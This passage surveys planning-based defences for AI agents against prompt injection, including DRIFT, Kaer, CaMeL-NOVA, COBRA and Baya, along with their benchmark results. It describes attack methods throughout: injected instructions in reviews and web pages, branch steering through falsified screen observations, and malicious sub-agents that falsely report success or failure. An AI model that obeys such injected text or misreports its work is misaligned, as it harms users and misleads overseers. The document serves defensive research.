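Gong and Deng also acknowledge that if the user says "Pay the bill in the email", the planner can predict a payment but not which account should receive it. PlanGuard's planner also reads the tool definitions, so a malicious description could affect the reference set, which is the problem ACE was designed to avoid. The set doesn't specify the order or number of calls, so an injection could make the agent book the same flight several times, and every call would match exactly.

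### DRIFT: judging each departure

*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also starts with a plan made before the agent reads anything untrusted, but it can add to the plan later. Its planner writes the expected sequence of tool calls and a checklist for each call that gives the required arguments and where their values should come from. If the user asks for a flight from Paris to London and an injection asks for one from London to New York, both requests use the same tool, but the checklist lets DRIFT detect the difference.

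When a call departs from the plan, DRIFT's validator first classifies the tool. "Read" tools only look things up, "write" tools change data, and "execute" tools affect third parties, for example by sending an email. DRIFT automatically allows unexpected calls to read tools. For the other two classes, a model judges whether the call fits the user's original request. If it does, DRIFT adds the call to the plan; otherwise, it asks the user.

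After the booking fails, DRIFT would let the agent search for other flights immediately. The model would then approve or reject a booking at 11 a.m. This makes DRIFT more useful than PlanGuard here, but the model has no way to check whether the user has a meeting in London at noon. If it accepts any Friday morning flight as fitting the request, DRIFT lets the agent book one without asking the user.

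Allowing all read calls also carries some risk, because an attacker could get the agent to open a web address that contains private data. Each extra page the agent reads may contain another injection.

DRIFT's third component, the isolator, is a model that checks each tool result for instructions that conflict with the user's request. Ordinary software then masks those instructions before the result enters the agent's memory. This can stop attacks that need no extra tool call, such as an instruction to recommend a particular hotel in the final answer.

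Li and colleagues measured the effect of each component on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini:

| Agent | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive agent | 63.6% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| With a fixed plan | 43.2% | 36.2% | 2.1% |
| With a plan and validator | 58.5% | 45.8% | 5.4% |
| With all three parts | 57.3% | 50.9% | 1.4% |
| With the isolator only | 61.5% | 50.1% | 9.0% |

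The validator recovered about three quarters of the utility lost under the fixed plan, but it also more than doubled the attack success rate. Adding the isolator brought that rate below its level before the validator was added. However, the isolator has to read untrusted text and recognise attacks in it, and plans are supposed to make that kind of judgement unnecessary.

Li and colleagues tried to fool the isolator with text claiming that no instructions conflicted with the user's request, which raised the attack success rate to 2.05%. An automated search for more effective wording reached 1.97%. These results are encouraging, but the search used only a few sampled cases, so a more determined attacker might do better.

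The results for longer tasks support letting the plan change during execution. Fixed and changeable plans had similar success rates on tasks that needed one or two calls. On tasks that needed three or more, success fell sharply with a fixed plan but stayed stable when the validator could extend the plan.

DRIFT's utility was 18.9 percentage points higher than CaMeL's without an attack and 15.5 points higher under attack, although CaMeL stopped every attack. DRIFT used 2.37 million tokens in total, compared with 0.82 million for the undefended agent and 6.09 million for CaMeL. With GPT-4o, DRIFT reduced the attack success rate from 51.7% to 1.7%.

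### What a judging model should see

Xiang and colleagues, one of whom also worked on DRIFT, think an attacker who adapts to DRIFT may still be able to mislead its models. They agree that some security decisions need a model, because rules can't determine whether every proposed change makes sense for the user's task. But they want to restrict what the model sees and what it can decide.

For the full flight, software could show the model a short record of the proposed change: departure moves from 9 a.m. to 11 a.m., the route and day stay the same, and the fare rises by €15. The record would leave out the airline's message, so the model wouldn't see a claim that the passenger had already agreed, but a false fare in the record could still mislead it.

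Xiang and colleagues also suggest that a model could write a small checking program for each result before the agent reads it. In their example, the program takes a company's revenue from the correct cell of a table, checks that it is a number and ignores all surrounding text. A similar program could accept a flight number only from the relevant field of a search result.

Neither method can determine whether the user would accept a later flight. Xiang and colleagues argue that even a perfect model can't resolve this kind of ambiguity without the user's help. To reduce interruptions, they suggest an agent could ask such questions at the start. Here it could ask, "If the 9 a.m. flight is full, may I book a later one?"

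### Kaer: repairing the plan from a fixed list of failures

*Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with ACE, restricts the planner's information further. It is designed for multi-agent systems, in which a central program called the orchestrator divides a task among specialised agents. Any of those agents may be malicious, but Kaer trusts the orchestrator, the planner, the tools and the policies.

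A Kaer plan is an ordered list of subtasks. Each subtask specifies one agent, the capabilities it may use, a plain-language instruction and any earlier results it needs. For the flight, a booking agent might reserve the seat, and a calendar agent might then add the flight to the user's calendar.

If the booking agent can't finish, it must report one of 12 predefined failure conditions, such as a temporary fault, a missing input, information not found or constraints that can't be satisfied. The system records a thirteenth when an agent doesn't reply in time. The planner receives the condition in a fixed template, with suggestions for repairing the plan, but none of the agent's text. This resembles endorsement in FIDES, because the planner may act on untrusted information only in a narrow form.

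The planner can then repair the plan in seven ways:

- run the subtask again;
- rewrite its instruction;
- change its capabilities;
- give it to another agent;
- add a subtask;
- remove a subtask;
- change which results a subtask receives.

A repair can combine several of these changes but can't alter completed subtasks. Before accepting it, the orchestrator checks that each agent offers the capabilities the new plan assigns to it, that the user has authorised them for the task, and that each result goes only to agents allowed to receive it. If a repair needs a capability outside the task's policy, the user has to approve it. Each task also has a limit on how many failures can trigger repairs, so a malicious agent can't make the system replan forever.

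In the flight example, the booking agent would probably report that it can't satisfy the constraints. The suggested repairs include relaxing the constraint, so the planner might change the instruction to "Book any Friday morning flight from Paris to London". The booking agent can then find the free seat on the 11 a.m. flight, even though the planner has no information about it.

None of the policy checks would prevent this change, since booking the later flight needs no new capability. Kaer could therefore relax a condition the user cared about without asking them. A malicious booking agent could also falsely report that the 9 a.m. flight was full, because the fixed list limits what an agent can report but doesn't ensure that the report is true.

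### How well repairs worked

Mallick and colleagues built the Cintra benchmark, in which each of 14 tasks contains an obstacle that appears only during execution. For example, a document reader may be broken, or the necessary figure may be on a web page that the request didn't mention. They combined these tasks with 14 attack goals, and the malicious agent was always the one that reads files. Each system completed 70 runs without an attack and 820 with one.

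The evaluation compared Kaer with Magentic-One, a multi-agent system without a defence, and with ControlValve, which sets before execution which agents may run and what instructions they may receive. It also included a version of Kaer in which agents could describe failures in free text. The table gives utility without an attack, then the attack success rate.

| System | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
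|---|---|---|---|
| Kaer | 64.3%, 7.7% | 65.7%, 12.0% | 41.4%, 20.1% |
| Kaer with free-text reports | 74.3%, 24.3% | 60.0%, 23.7% | 51.4%, 27.7% |
| ControlValve | 54.3%, 30.2% | 34.3%, 19.6% | 54.3%, 21.3% |
| Magentic-One | 91.4%, 65.0% | 78.6%, 52.2% | 84.3%, 49.9% |

On GPT-5.6 Sol, using the fixed list instead of free text cut successful attacks by about two thirds and lowered utility by 10 points. On GPT-5.6 Terra, Kaer completed slightly more tasks with the fixed list. With only 14 tasks, small differences in utility may not mean much. But Kaer completed far fewer tasks than Magentic-One on all three models, so its security substantially reduces its utility.

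With both GPT models, Kaer solved the same 8 tasks and rarely completed the other 6. Most of those 6 required a fact that an agent had discovered, such as where some data was stored, and agents can't use the fixed list to pass such a fact to the planner. If the airline had moved all its London bookings to a partner's website, the booking agent could report that it hadn't found the information but couldn't give the planner the new address.

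Many of the remaining attacks avoided replanning. A malicious agent could report success and put an instruction in its result, and Kaer then passed that result to the next agent that needed it. If the next agent followed the instruction, it acted with its own permissions. The malicious agent could also reply "Done" without doing any work. In the flight example, the calendar agent might then record a flight that nobody had booked.

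Honest agents could cause a similar problem. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, every agent had reported success in about a third of the failed runs without an attack. Kaer replans only after a reported failure, so it never replanned in these runs.

Mallick and colleagues therefore added a model that checks each successful result. Like PlanGuard's checking model, it reads untrusted text, but its answer can do much less harm. If an attacker fools PlanGuard's model, the agent can make a call that the rule check alone would have blocked. Kaer's model can only accept the result, which Kaer would have done without the check, or choose a failure from the fixed list, which the malicious agent could have done itself.

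When the malicious agent always reported success, this check reduced the attack success rate from 13.4% to 3.2% on GPT-5.6 Sol and from 13.0% to 3.2% on GPT-5.6 Terra. Utility stayed about the same on both models. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, utility rose from 29 to 38 completed runs out of 70, matching ControlValve.

An attacker who knows the list can still use it to request more data. For example, an agent might repeatedly report a missing input to get the planner to send it the results of earlier subtasks. Kaer limits this through the repair budget and the rules on which agents may receive each result. If those rules are too permissive, the agent could obtain private data without breaking them.

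### Nine defences on tasks that change

*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method with nine other defences on *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark by several of DRIFT's developers. The benchmark's open-ended tasks cover shopping, GitHub and daily life. All the agents used Qwen3 235B, an open-weight model.

Six of the defences had low attack success rates but completed few tasks: CaMeL, DRIFT, two injection detectors, a filter that removes unnecessary tools, and Progent, which limits what each tool may do. The other three (repeating the user's request, marking untrusted text and a third detector) completed more tasks but stopped few attacks. Summers and colleagues' method completed 61% of tasks, and no attack succeeded.

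DRIFT is in the same group as CaMeL, which suggests that its advantage on AgentDojo may not extend to harder tasks. Li and colleagues had also found that every defence they tested with GPT-4o-mini did poorly on *AgentDyn*. CaMeL completed none of the tasks, while they judged DRIFT to have the best balance of utility and security.

Summers and colleagues' method records each tool's inputs and outputs in database tables and checks where a call's arguments came from. In the flight example, a policy might require the flight number to come from a search for Friday flights from Paris to London. If the agent tries to book a flight it found in an advertisement instead, the software blocks the call, reports which rule it broke and directs the agent to the search results. The agent then retries with a database query that shows where the new arguments come from.

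Summers and colleagues tested how much these explanations matter. Ending the task at the first violation lowered task success by 36.2% compared with no defence. Letting the agent continue after a generic warning lowered it by 10.5%, but a specific explanation raised it by 6.5%. All three versions reduced the attack success rate to about zero. An agent that can't make one call may still finish the task if it knows what it may do instead, but PlanGuard doesn't tell it.

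The comparison probably favours Summers and colleagues' own method. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to write policies for each task, guided by examples they had edited by hand. One shopping policy includes a specific warning to the agent about product numbers that appear only in instructions injected into reviews. Some policies also use a model to look for instructions in untrusted text, so the method doesn't rely entirely on tracking data.

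The test included only one kind of attack. Summers and colleagues left out the leading closed models because attacks like these consistently failed against them even without a defence. They report that Opus 4.8 recognised one attack as a "classic prompt-injection attack". *AgentDyn* also describes its attacks as relatively weak against the latest models and says its main aim was to measure the practical utility of defences.

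## CaMeL-NOVA and COBRA: planning for a screen the planner cannot see

The agents described so far call tools with names and defined inputs. A computer-use agent instead looks at screenshots and operates a mouse and keyboard, so it can use almost any program a person can. To book the flight from Paris to London, it would open the airline's website, fill in the search form and click a result.

Computer use is a hard setting for a fixed plan. The call `send_email(to, subject, body)` makes clear what will happen, and a policy can check the recipient. But as Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, a call like `click(640, 410)` could log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is at that point on the screen. Ordinary computer-use agents take a new screenshot before each action, but a screenshot may contain text and images from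 strangers, so a planner that must avoid untrusted content can't look at it.

Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to this setting as CaMeL-NOVA (NOVA stands for "Navigating via Observation, Verification, and Action"). The planner writes a complete program before any model looks at the screen, so the program has to include a branch for each situation the planner expects. CaMeL-NOVA leaves out CaMeL's policies because a policy for `click` would have nothing meaningful to check.

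### Observe, verify, act

Each part of a CaMeL-NOVA plan has three steps:

1. **Observe.** The program asks a quarantined model that can read images to describe the screen.
2. **Verify.** Another call to a quarantined model compares that description with a condition the planner wrote in advance. It returns OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN.
3. **Act.** The interpreter selects the matching branch, and the program clicks or types. A quarantined model supplies the coordinates for each click.

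Suppose the airline's website sometimes covers its search form with a cookie notice. A short plan for the start of the task might be:

```
page = summarize_screenshot("Describe the page and anything covering it.")
notice = verify_hypothesis(page, "A cookie notice is visible.")

if notice == "OK":
    button = find("the button that accepts cookies")
    if button is not None:
        click(button)
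        wait()

box = find("the box for the departure city")
if box is not None:
    click(box)
    type_text("Paris")
else:
    mark_fail()
```

If the answer is OK, the program looks for the button, clicks it and then fills in the form. If the answer is FAIL or UNKNOWN, it skips the button and fills in the form. The planner wrote both branches in advance and isn't told which one the program took. An instruction hidden in the page can't make the program open the user's mailbox, because no branch does that.

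A real plan makes more allowance for steps that fail. Foerster and colleagues' published example tries four descriptions of the accept button, looking for each first in the screenshot and then in the text of the page's elements. They put routines like this in the planner's standing instructions, along with advice on checking whether a browser is open and recovering from a failed click, so the planner has to work out only what is specific to the task.

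### Ten times as many branches

Foerster and colleagues compared the plans their system wrote for OSWorld with CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo. They also tested a version of their system without the three-step method. The averages per plan were:

| | AgentDojo plans | OSWorld, without the method | OSWorld, CaMeL-NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
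| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |

In any one run, about half of a CaMeL-NOVA plan is fallbacks that don't execute. In AgentDojo plans, 79% of branch conditions test only values inside the program, such as a loop counter, compared with 9% in CaMeL-NOVA plans. Most of the other CaMeL-NOVA conditions depend on a quarantined model's output or on whether an earlier click worked. Plans for the Chrome browser were the longest, with about 51 tool calls and 52 branches each.

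The extra branches are necessary. On the same 60 tasks, with three attempts at each, CaMeL-NOVA completed 35 and the version without the method completed 11. The simpler plans tended to continue after a failed step, so one error led to others. These plans worked mainly for short jobs like changing a font size.

Foerster and colleagues say one advantage of an explicit plan is that a user can inspect it before it runs. That seems realistic for a three-line plan that reads a calendar and sends an email, but few users would check a 213-line plan with 40 branches.

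Even a long plan can fail to cover the situation the agent is in. One OSWorld task is "Browse the natural products database". The browser is already open at drugs.com, which has such a section several clicks away, but the planner can't see the screen. A plan by Gemini 3 Pro checked for a few databases that the model had learned about in training and, if none was open, searched for one. A plan by GPT-5 explored the open site first, as an agent that could see the screen would probably have done without being told.

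### What the OSWorld percentages count

Foerster and colleagues report that CaMeL-NOVA keeps up to 57% of the performance of frontier models and improves smaller open models by up to 19%. Both figures depend on the tasks counted and the number of attempts allowed.

Three models ran as ordinary agents, with one attempt per task and at most 15 steps. CaMeL-NOVA then ran with GPT-5 as the planner and one of the three models reading the screen, mostly on tasks that the same model had already solved alone.

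| Model that sees the screen | Tasks | One attempt | Three attempts | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 it had solved alone | 28.4% | 52.3% | 56.9% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 76 it had solved alone | 28.9% | 48.7% | 63.2% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 it had solved alone | 41.7% | 58.3% | 65.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | all 339 with automatic checks | 15.0% | 22.7% | not tested |

The 57% figure is the first row's result after five attempts. Claude needed only one attempt at each of those 109 tasks, and CaMeL-NOVA solved 28% of them in one attempt. The selection is also a little unfair to CaMeL-NOVA, because Claude would probably fail some of the same tasks on a second run. But the 15-step limit also excluded longer tasks, and Claude scored 37.7% here, compared with its published score of 58.1% with 50 steps.

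The 19% comes from the last row. On its own, UI-TARS, an open model with 7 billion parameters, solved 60 of the 339 tasks in one attempt, while CaMeL-NOVA solved 77 in three attempts. OSWorld counts another 30 tasks as successes by default, so the totals become 90 and 107, a relative gain of 19%. With one attempt each, adding the planner reduced the number of tasks solved from 60 to 51.

The scores for several attempts are pass@k figures, which Foerster and colleagues describe as an upper bound because they assume someone can pick out the successful attempt. The benchmark also starts every attempt from a clean copy of the computer, which isn't possible on a user's own machine. The one-attempt column is therefore usually closer to what a user would experience.

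The planner mattered more than the model reading the screen. On the 60 UI-TARS tasks, the three screen models scored within four points of each other after five attempts. When Foerster and colleagues varied the planner on 17 tasks, GPT-5 completed 12, Grok-4 completed 10, and the other seven planners completed 4 to 6 each.

They also built a version on FIDES, in which the planner chooses one action at a time and may read yes-or-no answers about the screen. It completed about the same share of the 60 tasks in five attempts. But it resends the whole history to the planner at every step, so it used 29.6 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, compared with 1.88 times as many for CaMeL-NOVA.

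Two outside tests in October 2026 gave much lower scores. Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CUA*, ran the system on 400 WebArena tasks without attacks, five times each with three recent models. It completed 13.2% of tasks on average, compared with 55.1% for an undefended agent. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because GPT-5 still wrote all the plans while the undefended agent ran on newer models such as Claude Opus 5. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, found that no attack succeeded against the system, but it completed only 8.3% of a 36-task sample from OSWorld, compared with 58.3% for an undefended agent. Both teams were comparing it with their own systems, but their results are closer to the one-attempt figures above than to the headline figure of 57%.

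### Branch steering

Suppose the airline's page has no cookie notice, but something an attacker placed there leads the quarantined model to report one. The interpreter enters the cookie branch and clicks at the location the model gives for the button, which might open the attacker's website. Foerster and colleagues use the term "branch steering" for attacks like this, in which false observations send execution down a branch the plan already contains.

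Control-flow integrity doesn't rule this out, because the planner wrote the condition, the branch and the click. The attacker influenced only two values, the answer to the question and the position of the button.

The damage an attacker can do depends on what the plan contains, because the agent cannot take an action that is not in it. According to Foerster and colleagues, one false answer can be enough to send the agent to the wrong website or make the task fail. To steal money, an attacker would need a plan that already includes a payment and would have to falsify at least two answers consistently, such as the positions of the recipient field and the confirm button. To steal data, the attacker would need a plan that both reads and sends data.

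A similar attack can succeed even when the plan has no branches. Choudhary and colleagues gave the system a task that required it to upvote a particular forum post. In four of five runs, hostile content on the page made the system downvote a different post. The program followed the same steps as it would have without the attack, and only the coordinates were wrong. A shorter plan with fewer conditions would therefore offer little protection.

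### Asking a second model

Because rules can't distinguish a good pair of coordinates from a bad one, Foerster and colleagues tried having other models check the quarantined model's answers. One check compares a proposed click with the list of elements from which the browser draws the page. The other has a second model, from a different company, compare the answer with the screenshot. If either check detects a problem, the run stops.

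They tested each check on ten runs of an attack that imitates a cookie notice, and used a more advanced form of the attack for the second check.

| | Attacks detected | Harmless tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Page structure | 6 of 10 | 4 of 17 |
| Page structure and screenshot | 5 of 10 | 3 of 17 |

Since the attacks differed, the table doesn't show which check is better. Neither is good enough to rely on. Almost all the false alarms were real cookie notices flagged as fake, and in Chrome they affected three of eight tasks. The models had also been told specifically to look for attacks in advertisements. Foerster and colleagues found that a broader search would cover more attacks but stop more legitimate tasks.

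An attack using a specially altered image got past both checks, even at a setting that allowed many false alarms. With both checks in place, the agent also used 6.57 times as many tokens as an undefended one.

### COBRA: limits attached to each branch

In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (October 2026), Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues proposed limiting what each branch can do, so that a false answer causes less harm. Their system, COBRA, checks the effects of a click instead of its coordinates. When someone clicks "Book", the browser sends the airline's server a request with a destination address and often named fields, which software can read.

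COBRA prepares the limits before anything untrusted reaches it:

1. The planner writes a branching program from the user's request and from descriptions of websites and tools that the user has approved.
2. If an important value is missing, such as a spending limit, COBRA asks the user for it.
3. Ordinary software finds all the branches in the program.
4. The planner adds limits to each branch, stating which sites and tools it may use and which values it may send.

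While the program runs, a quarantined model reads the screen and reports values in a set format, such as a number for a price. COBRA inserts those values into the current branch's limits. An outer branch's limits still apply inside inner branches, and a branch's permissions end when the program leaves it. Two proxies (programs that all outgoing traffic must pass through) check every web request and tool call against these limits.

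If the user wants a Friday flight under €150, the booking branch might allow only a request to the airline's booking address with Friday's date and a price below €150. A click that leads to another website would fail this check, regardless of the quarantined model's output.

More detailed descriptions of a website let COBRA set more precise limits. COBRA uses "sitemap" to mean a list of the operations a website offers and the fields each one takes. Without an approved sitemap, COBRA can restrict only which sites the agent contacts. On a set of WASP attacks, this restriction blocked all 5 that led to another site but none of the 14 that misused the same site, for example by adding an access key to a project when the user had asked only for a comment. With sitemaps, COBRA blocked all 19. Two more attacks changed only the meaning of a permitted message, which neither version can check.

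Websites rarely publish such sitemaps. Zingrillo and colleagues wrote a program that explores a site and drafts one. Its drafts included every necessary operation for 18 of 25 website tasks, but someone still has to review each draft and update it when the site changes.

To test the whole system, Zingrillo and colleagues built STEER-Bench, which has 101 tasks and 199 attack cases. No attack succeeded against COBRA. On the 74 cases that other agents could attempt, attacks succeeded 89.5% of the time against the earlier design without limits and 94.4% against a reactive agent. Without attacks, COBRA completed 97% as many tasks as the earlier design and wrongly blocked four of 138 runs. Of 1,312 attacks from four published benchmarks, the researchers considered 1,259 within COBRA's scope, and COBRA blocked all of those.

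There are reasons for some caution about the zero on STEER-Bench. Each of its nine groups of attacks targets one of COBRA's own components. An attack counts as successful only if the harmful action breaks the limits in force at that moment, so harm that the limits allow might not count. Zingrillo and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows how COBRA works but can't adapt to the particular plan. Foerster and colleagues had assumed an attacker who could roughly predict the plan, and found that plans for the same kind of task often repeat the same routines.

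COBRA can still enter the wrong branch. For example, an advertisement might lead the quarantined model to report a fare of €140 when the real fare is €400. The proxy can block the booking request if it includes the price, but Zingrillo and colleagues acknowledge that COBRA has no reliable way to detect the difference if the request contains only a flight number. The proxies also don't cover actions that bypass web requests and tool calls, such as an email program sending a message through its own protocol or an application writing a file.

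### When a separate planner helps

Zingrillo and colleagues measured utility on 361 tasks from OSWorld-MCP, a version of OSWorld that also offers tools. Every agent had up to five attempts, so the comparison is fairer than if some had five and others had one, but all the scores are still pass@k figures.

| Model that sees the screen | Acting alone | With COBRA | Planner in COBRA |
|---|---|---|---|
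| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 23.5% | 36.8% | GPT-5 |
| OpenCUA-7B | 23.8% | 32.4% | GPT-5 |
| OpenCUA-32B | 30.7% | 33.2% | GPT-5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42.1% | 25.5% | Kimi K2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51.0% | 38.8% | Claude Sonnet 5 |

Adding GPT-5 as a planner raised OpenCUA-7B's score by 8.6 percentage points, and its score did not fall in any application. The larger OpenCUA-32B gained only 2.5 points, or nine tasks. With the planner, it completed more tasks in Writer, Impress, VLC and VS Code, and more that combined several applications. It completed fewer in Chrome (13, down from 17), the spreadsheet program Calc (6, down from 9) and the mail program Thunderbird (8, down from 9).

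Zingrillo and colleagues suggest that a planner that can't see the screen helps less as the model that can see it improves, and may rule out approaches that model would have found for itself. The two OpenCUA results fit this, but two models are weak evidence, and UI-TARS gained 13.3 points although it is about the same size as OpenCUA-7B. The first three rows also mix two effects. The small models lost the freedom to react but gained help from GPT-5, a much more capable model, so the gains don't show that planning without seeing the screen is useful in itself.

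The last two rows separate these effects better, because the same model plans and reads the screen. In those rows, the score fell by 12.2 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and 16.6 for Kimi K2.5. This comparison is more relevant to a user who already has a strong model, and it suggests that COBRA's security reduces the number of tasks the model can complete by roughly a quarter to two fifths.

Foerster and colleagues are more optimistic and expect blind planning to improve as models get better at reasoning. Both views could be right, because a better planner could complete more tasks and still fall further behind an agent that can see the screen. Neither team tested a planner as recent as the strongest models of late 2026. In Seip and colleagues' tests, replacing a Qwen planner with GPT-5.6 Luna raised CaMeL-NOVA's completion rate from 18.5% to 27.7% on one set of attacked tasks but left it at 8.3%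 on OSWorld.

It is unclear whether COBRA itself improves on CaMeL-NOVA's utility. Zingrillo and colleagues report that, on 86 tasks both teams had used, COBRA completed 36 and CaMeL-NOVA completed 22. But the 22 matches CaMeL-NOVA's total after three attempts, while COBRA had five attempts and tools that CaMeL-NOVA lacked.

To rely less on repeated attempts, the planner can write five plans for the same request and merge them into one program before the run. This raised the number of tasks that UI-TARS completed on the first attempt from 78 to 105, but each task cost about $0.59, compared with $0.33 for the standard method with retries.

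None of the 361 tasks had an approved sitemap, so these scores are for the weaker form of COBRA, which restricts only which sites the agent contacts. Nobody has measured how many OSWorld tasks COBRA would complete with the stronger limits that stopped the same-site attacks.

### Showing the planner part of the screen

Much of a screen comes from the user's own software or the website's owner, and outsiders can't change it. Choudhary and colleagues therefore give the planner a screenshot after software has covered everything outsiders could have written. The planner writes a short program for the next action only. If it needs something from a covered area, such as the text of a review, it specifies in the program what to ask a quarantined model and how to use the answer. Another model uses the covered screenshot to find the place to click.

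This system, Secure-CUA, completed 53.6% of the 400 WebArena tasks, close to the undefended agent's 55.1% and four times CaMeL-NOVA's rate. It used about 10% more tokens than the undefended agent and took about three times as long. The result suggests that CaMeL-NOVA's lower completion rate on these tasks came mostly from planning without any view of the screen, and that separating the planner from untrusted content lowers it much less. But Choudhary and colleagues wrote the covering rules by hand for four websites and did not test Secure-CUA against attacks. Their security claim relies on a proof that assumes the rules cover everything an attacker controls.

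Seip and colleagues generate the rules automatically. Their system, SA-CUA, starts with the whole screen covered and uncovers only the elements it identifies as trusted. On 160 screens that they labelled by hand, it never uncovered free text written by outsiders, but it left between 62% and 77% of the trusted elements covered. No attack succeeded against it. With the Qwen planner, it completed 31% of the tasks in the OSWorld sample, compared with 8% for CaMeL-NOVA, but this was about half the undefended agent's rate.

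A mistake in these rules matters more than it would in CaMeL-NOVA. If the rules miss a comment on a forum page, its untrusted text goes straight to the planner, which can write new actions. CaMeL-NOVA's planner finishes before the page loads, so the same comment could at most change which branch the program takes or where it clicks.

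## Baya: compiling a web task into a program

CaMeL-NOVA's programs need so many branches because its planner writes them without access to the screen. Baya gives the planner a documented set of functions for each website, such as one that searches for products and one that puts a product in the cart. The planner can then write a program that calls these functions, without needing any information about how the pages look. Chow, Zhu and colleagues built Baya for four websites and tested it on them in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*.

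Several of them had already argued for this approach in May 2026. *Position* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) contends that the reactive loop is the wrong default for web agents. A single product page can combine a seller's listing, customers' reviews, advertisements and the shop's own buttons, and a reactive agent reads all of it just before choosing an action. The paper proposes "compile-and-execute" instead, in which the agent writes a complete program from the user's request before contacting the website. It would keep the reactive loop for tasks that need it.

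Giving a reactive agent the same functions would not be enough to protect it, because it would still read text written by strangers before choosing its next call. In one of Piet and colleagues' examples, an instruction hidden in a product review makes an agent add a product to the cart when the user asked only for a summary.

### Functions in place of clicks

Chow and colleagues call the set of functions for a website its Trusted Website API. Each function's documentation covers its inputs and outputs, what must be true before the call, what the call changes and which errors it can return. The product search, for example, takes a text query and returns a list of products, each with a code, name, price, rating and stock status. It changes nothing on the site and returns an empty list if nothing matches.

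Some functions call the website's API, and others run a script that controls a headless browser. In both cases the code is written in advance, so no model has to find a button on the screen. This prevents the attack in which a hostile page gives CaMeL-NOVA false coordinates for a click.

Chow and colleagues put considerable work into writing these interfaces by hand. GitLab's own programming interface has 1,028 operations, but some actions are available only on its web pages. Postmill, the forum software in the test, has only 16 operations, which cover a third of the forum's tasks and leave out voting and replying. Existing documentation can also be wrong. The shop's documentation describes product options as optional, but adding a shirt to the cart fails unless the request includes a size and colour.

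Someone has to repeat this work for every new website and update the functions when a site changes. A model could help, but it would probably need to explore live pages, where it might read an injection. Piet and colleagues describe how a hostile review could make the model write a review-reading function that also sends data to an attacker. Every later program that used the function would leak data, even if its planner had never seen an untrusted page. The researchers suggest checking the requests each function makes against its documentation and having a person review the function before use.

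ACE assumes that the apps themselves may be malicious. Baya trusts the website's owner and the code behind each function, but treats anything written by sellers, reviewers or other third parties as untrusted.

### Buying headphones

Suppose a user asks Baya to add the highest-rated noise-cancelling headphones under $200 to the cart. The planner is a coding agent, such as Claude Code, running in a sandbox with no network access and no passwords. It searches a short catalogue of the shop's functions, reads the full documentation for the ones it needs and writes a program, which might look like this:

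```
def main():
    products = search_products("noise cancelling headphones")
    matches = [p for p in products
               if p.in_stock and p.price < 200
               and p.rating is not None]
    if not matches:
        return "No matching headphones found"
    best = max(matches, key=lambda p: p.rating)
    add_to_cart(sku=best.sku)
    return best.name
```

The program searches for headphones, discards those that are out of stock, unrated or too expensive, and adds the highest-rated one left to the cart.

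The coding agent also writes tests that replace the shop with invented responses. One test might include a $250 pair with a perfect rating, to check that the program doesn't choose it. In others, the simulated shop returns an empty list, a missing price or a server error. The tests can show whether the program handles foreseeable problems, but they can't prove that it will work on the real site.

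A separate engine then runs the program on the live shop. Suppose a review of a $2,000 pair contains an instruction for AI agents to ignore the user's budget. The instruction has no effect, because ordinary code in the program compares the price with the $200 budget and no model reads the review. But if a seller posts enough false reviews to raise the rating of a $190 pair, the program may well choose it.

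Some requests need more judgement. If the user wants to know which reviewers found the ear cups too small, a search for the word "small" would miss reviewers who used other words. The program can instead send the relevant reviews to a quarantined model, which returns its answer as a value. In the tests, only 11 of 627 programs called a model while running.

### Repairing a program that fails

The headphones program doesn't specify a quantity. If the documentation marks the quantity as optional but the live shop requires it, the tests will pass and the real call will fail. Chow and colleagues describe a case of this problem involving a shop's wishlist. When the headphones call fails, the program reports the error and stops. The coding agent receives the error report and the old program and adds the missing quantity, and the engine runs the new version. Baya allows up to three such repairs.

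Information from the live site can reach the planner only through the error report, so the report's contents matter for security. Suppose a seller puts an instruction to change the user's delivery address in a product's name, and the shop's error message quotes that name. If the coding agent received the full message, it would read the seller's instruction just before writing a new program that can call any of the shop's functions. The new program could then change the address, even though the first program was fixed in advance.

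Baya therefore passes on only diagnostic messages that the trusted interface generates itself. These messages can report a missing quantity or an invalid filter, but they must not include a product name, a review or any other value from the site. They also can't safely repeat the program's request, because the values in it may have come from an earlier response.

This protection depends on whoever builds the interface. Chow and colleagues treat a function that copies untrusted text into an error message as breaching its contract, and they exclude that case from their threat model. Kaer's planner is less exposed to this mistake because it receives only a failure type from a fixed list. Baya's error messages are more specific, which makes them more useful for correcting code, but one badly written function could let an attacker use them.

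Repairs also have practical limits. A program that returns the wrong answer without an error does not trigger a repair. If a program fails after adding the headphones to the cart, a second run could add another pair unless the new version checks whether they are already there.

### How much comes from the interface

Chow and colleagues compared Baya with two reactive agents on 581 WebArena Verified tasks, covering a shop, the shop's administration pages, GitLab and the Postmill forum. One reactive agent had only a browser, and the other also had Baya's functions and its written advice about each site. Averaged over three models, Baya completed 77.8% of the tasks, the reactive agent with the functions 66.7%, and the browser-only agent 55.1%.

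| Model | Browser only | Browser and functions | Baya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 59.0% | 81.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50.9% | 70.7% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.0% | 70.4% | 72.8% |

The interface therefore accounts for about 11.6 percentage points of the improvement, and Baya's way of using it for another 11.1. Planning in advance does not seem to explain the second gain. An earlier version of Baya also fixed its plan in advance, in a JSON format with loops, conditions and filters, but it completed only about 59% of the tasks, fewer than the reactive agent with the same kind of interface.

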